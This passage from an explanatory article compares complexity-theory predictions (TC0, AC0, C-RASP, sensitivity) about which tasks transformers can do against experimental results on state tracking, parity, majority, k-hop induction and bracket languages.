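| GPT-6 Sol, general | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, solvable | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 |

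Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 17 items it finished on the solvable level, so it lost points there only by hitting the output limit. It finished too few items on the general level to show whether the same was true there. The GPT-6 models usually finished but still answered incorrectly. They read the individual changes almost perfectly, so their difficulty was combining them.

The theory does not predict these failures, since a model with a long enough chain of thought can recognize every regular language. Even without a chain of thought, the TC0 bound does not rule out success on the solvable level, where GPT-6 Sol did almost as badly as on the general level.

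Neither study tested newer models on StateBench, but Lee tried some of them on a related task. In this task, five people each start in a room, and each line of a document lists two of them who swap rooms. This is the word problem of S5 with swaps as inputs. Lee used five documents at each length.

With 1,000 swaps and no tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact final rooms for all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 each got four right, and Grok 4.7 got one. The other four models, including GPT-6 Luna, got none. One document happened to end with everybody back in their starting room, so a model could get it right without tracking the swaps. Neither study tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic also lists as always reasoning.

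Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, which fits the theory of chain of thought. It wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at each length. In another test by Lee, the open model Qwen3.8-27B had to multiply two permutations of five objects. It got 3 of 100 products right without visible reasoning and 96 with it. A constant-depth circuit can multiply two such permutations, so these failures are also not evidence about whether TC0 equals NC1.

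### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues carried out their comparison in October 2026. They turned each theory into a rule that labels a task "easy" or "hard" for transformers. Four of the rules are membership in the star-free languages, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. The other three come from outside automata theory:

- **MPC**, or massively parallel computation, treats the positions of the input as computers that exchange a limited amount of data for a fixed number of rounds.
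- **BAPO**, short for bounded attention prefix oracle, limits how much information can pass from the first part of the input to the rest.
- **Sensitivity** labels a task hard if, for random inputs, the number of single bits whose change would alter the answer grows in proportion to the input length.

The tasks fall into seven families:

- Boolean functions of all the bits: AND and OR (counted as one task), majority and parity.
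- Retrieval of the symbol at a given position, or the AND, OR or parity of the bits at two or three such positions.
- AND, OR or parity of two or three fixed positions that the model has to discover from examples.
- Binary addition.
- Correctly nested brackets of one or two types, with and without a limit on depth.
- k-hop induction, a chain of k lookups, for k = 1, 2 and 3.
- Questions about whether a graph contains a given edge or a path between two points.

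Altabaa and colleagues ran three kinds of test. In the first, four-layer transformers trained on up to 65,536 examples of one size, from 8 to 256, and then answered new examples of the same size. The second tested length generalization: models trained on sizes up to 32 and had to work at every tested size up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five random seeds each. In the third, five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received three worked examples and inputs of size up to 128, with reasoning turned off.

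A model counted as solving a task if its accuracy reached 90% at the largest size, after rescaling so that chance is 0% and perfect is 100%. For bracket languages and addition, Altabaa and colleagues did not rescale accuracy and counted an output as correct only if the whole sequence was correct. A task counted as easy if at least one seed or one language model solved it.

The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory's label matched the result. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the same results.

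| Theory | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Label every task "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover all the tasks, and it clearly beat the baseline for small transformers. For language models, no theory did better than labelling every task hard. The language models solved only AND/OR and the test for a given edge. They failed on majority, which much smaller transformers learned, so their training must matter as well as their architecture. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested.

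### Why "hard" labels hold up better

Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" labels were right in the same-size test, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" labels. For longer inputs, 27 of 34 "hard" labels and 33 of 68 "easy" labels were right. For language models, 38 of 40 "hard" labels and 11 of 69 "easy" labels were right. The difference is partly because most of the tasks turned out to be hard, and partly because the two labels mean different things.

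A "hard" label from an upper bound means that no transformer of a certain kind can do the task at all lengths, and training cannot overcome this limit once the inputs are long enough. An "easy" label is much less informative. For AC0 and TC0, it may mean only that the upper bound does not rule the task out, because a circuit class can contain tasks that no transformer can do. Under TC0, 17 of the 19 tasks were labelled easy, but small transformers learned only eight of those. Even when someone has constructed a transformer that does the task, training may not find its weights.

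Small transformers did not learn to test for an edge in a graph from the final answer alone, although their architecture can do the lookup. They solved the task at every size except 128 when the query came before the list of edges and the training data also labelled whether each edge matched the query.

A trained transformer can fail on a problem that a theory correctly labels hard, but for a different reason than the theory gives. Parity is hard according to star-free, AC0 and C-RASP, and trained transformers did fail on it, but they failed even with eight bits. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so the 65,536 training examples contained each string about 256 times on average, and the network could have stored all the answers. It still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of its training examples right. All three theories allow a transformer that computes parity at this length, so the obstacle was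 in the training.

### Majority and k-hop induction

The Majority results count against the theories based on hard attention, including the star-free languages, AC0 as Altabaa and colleagues use it, and BAPO. All three classify Majority as hard, but small transformers trained on at most 32 bits solved it at 256 bits. This shows that AC0 is a poor guide at that length, but it does not refute the theorem that places fixed-precision transformers in AC0, which concerns inputs so long that the number format cannot represent the counts.

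C-RASP has the opposite weakness. In one-hop induction, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol after it. In the string d b a d c a, the last a matches the a in third place, so the answer is d. A second hop starts from this d, goes back to the first d and returns b.

For a fixed number of hops and a fixed alphabet, the symbol returned is a star-free property of the string, so these tasks are in star-free, AC0 and TC0, and all three classes predict that they are easy. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP cannot express even one hop. A C-RASP program for one hop could also test whether a string contains two b's with only neutral letters between them, which C-RASP is known to be unable to do. The difficulty resembles that of the flip-flop, because the program has to determine which symbol came last.

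Small transformers learned one hop at every size, and 5 of the 27 combinations generalized to longer inputs. Counting over prefixes therefore doesn't capture attention's ability to look up a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues also quantified this gap theoretically. For lookups among 2ᵐ keys, a C-RASP program must have size at least about 2ᵐ/m, while one soft-attention head needs only about m stored numbers per position.

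The result is weaker evidence against C-RASP as a theory of transformers without position encodings, because the models that generalized on one hop used relative position encodings, which give a head its distance to each position. The version of C-RASP in the comparison lacks this information.

Longer chains count against the other theories. Transformers solved two hops only at size 8, and never solved three, though both are star-free.

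The evidence from bracket tasks is mixed. Among the compared theories based on automata or logic, only under C-RASP is nesting of unlimited depth easy for one type of bracket but hard for two. One seed of one combination, without position encodings, did generalize to 256 pairs of one type, while no seed did for two types. But no model generalized to 256 pairs when the depth was at most four, although this task is easy under every applicable theory. The scoring was strict, since a model had to name all the permitted next symbols correctly at each of 513 places.

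### Sensitivity as a rival explanation

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed in 2024 that transformers have trouble with parity because it is so sensitive to individual input bits. Flipping any one of n bits changes the parity, so its average sensitivity is n. Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. In a random 256-bit input, about 13 bits on average would each change the majority if flipped alone. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer's solutions for very sensitive functions are sharp and isolated, meaning that a small change in the weights spoils the answer. Such solutions are hard to find by training. This explains better than any of the circuit classes why transformers cannot learn parity on eight bits.

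The rival explanations are hard to separate because counters make a task sensitive. Replacing any one element of a sequence in a group with a different one changes the product, whereas a change before the last write in a flip-flop has no effect. Petty and colleagues make the stronger claim that a state-tracking problem is highly sensitive if and only if its monoid contains a group.

This is too strong for random inputs. If the three inputs of the toggle-and-reset machine are equally likely, a symbol can matter only if no reset follows it, so on average at most 1.5 symbols matter regardless of input length, even though the monoid contains C2. StateBench avoids this case by limiting the number of resets to 64. Petty and colleagues measured the share of steps at which a change to a variable could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 for R-trivial and aperiodic items, 0.76 for solvable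 ones and 0.75 for general ones.

These figures partly test whether sensitivity or the Krohn–Rhodes parts better explain the models' failures. Solvable and general items are about equally sensitive, but Gated DeltaNets solved the solvable items at every length and failed on long general ones. The Krohn–Rhodes parts can explain that difference, but sensitivity cannot. The commercial models failed on both solvable and general items, as one would expect if sensitivity were the main obstacle.

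Within the general level, the trained models made more errors on more sensitive items. If sensitivity made training difficult, starting with the least sensitive items might help. Petty and colleagues tried this, and it slightly improved transformers with rotary position encodings at the training lengths but made almost no difference to the other models.

Some tasks with low sensitivity are also hard. The parity of two or three bits at given positions depends only on those bits and the digits of their addresses, yet Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers did not learn to compute it on long inputs. Sensitivity predicted difficulty for only one task in their comparison, the parity of all the input bits.

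Petty and colleagues also applied their measure to CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with given inputs and expected outputs. They followed the path each program takes for its input and unrolled any loops. Many samples had very low sensitivity, many others very high, and the rest were spread in between. They conclude that real code often requires tracking states that cycle.

The measurement does not show this, because a program can be sensitive without any counter. For example, when a loop builds a word by appending one letter at a time, every step affects the output, but the program never returns to an earlier state. The CruxEval analysis also measured only the programs, not how often language models get them wrong.
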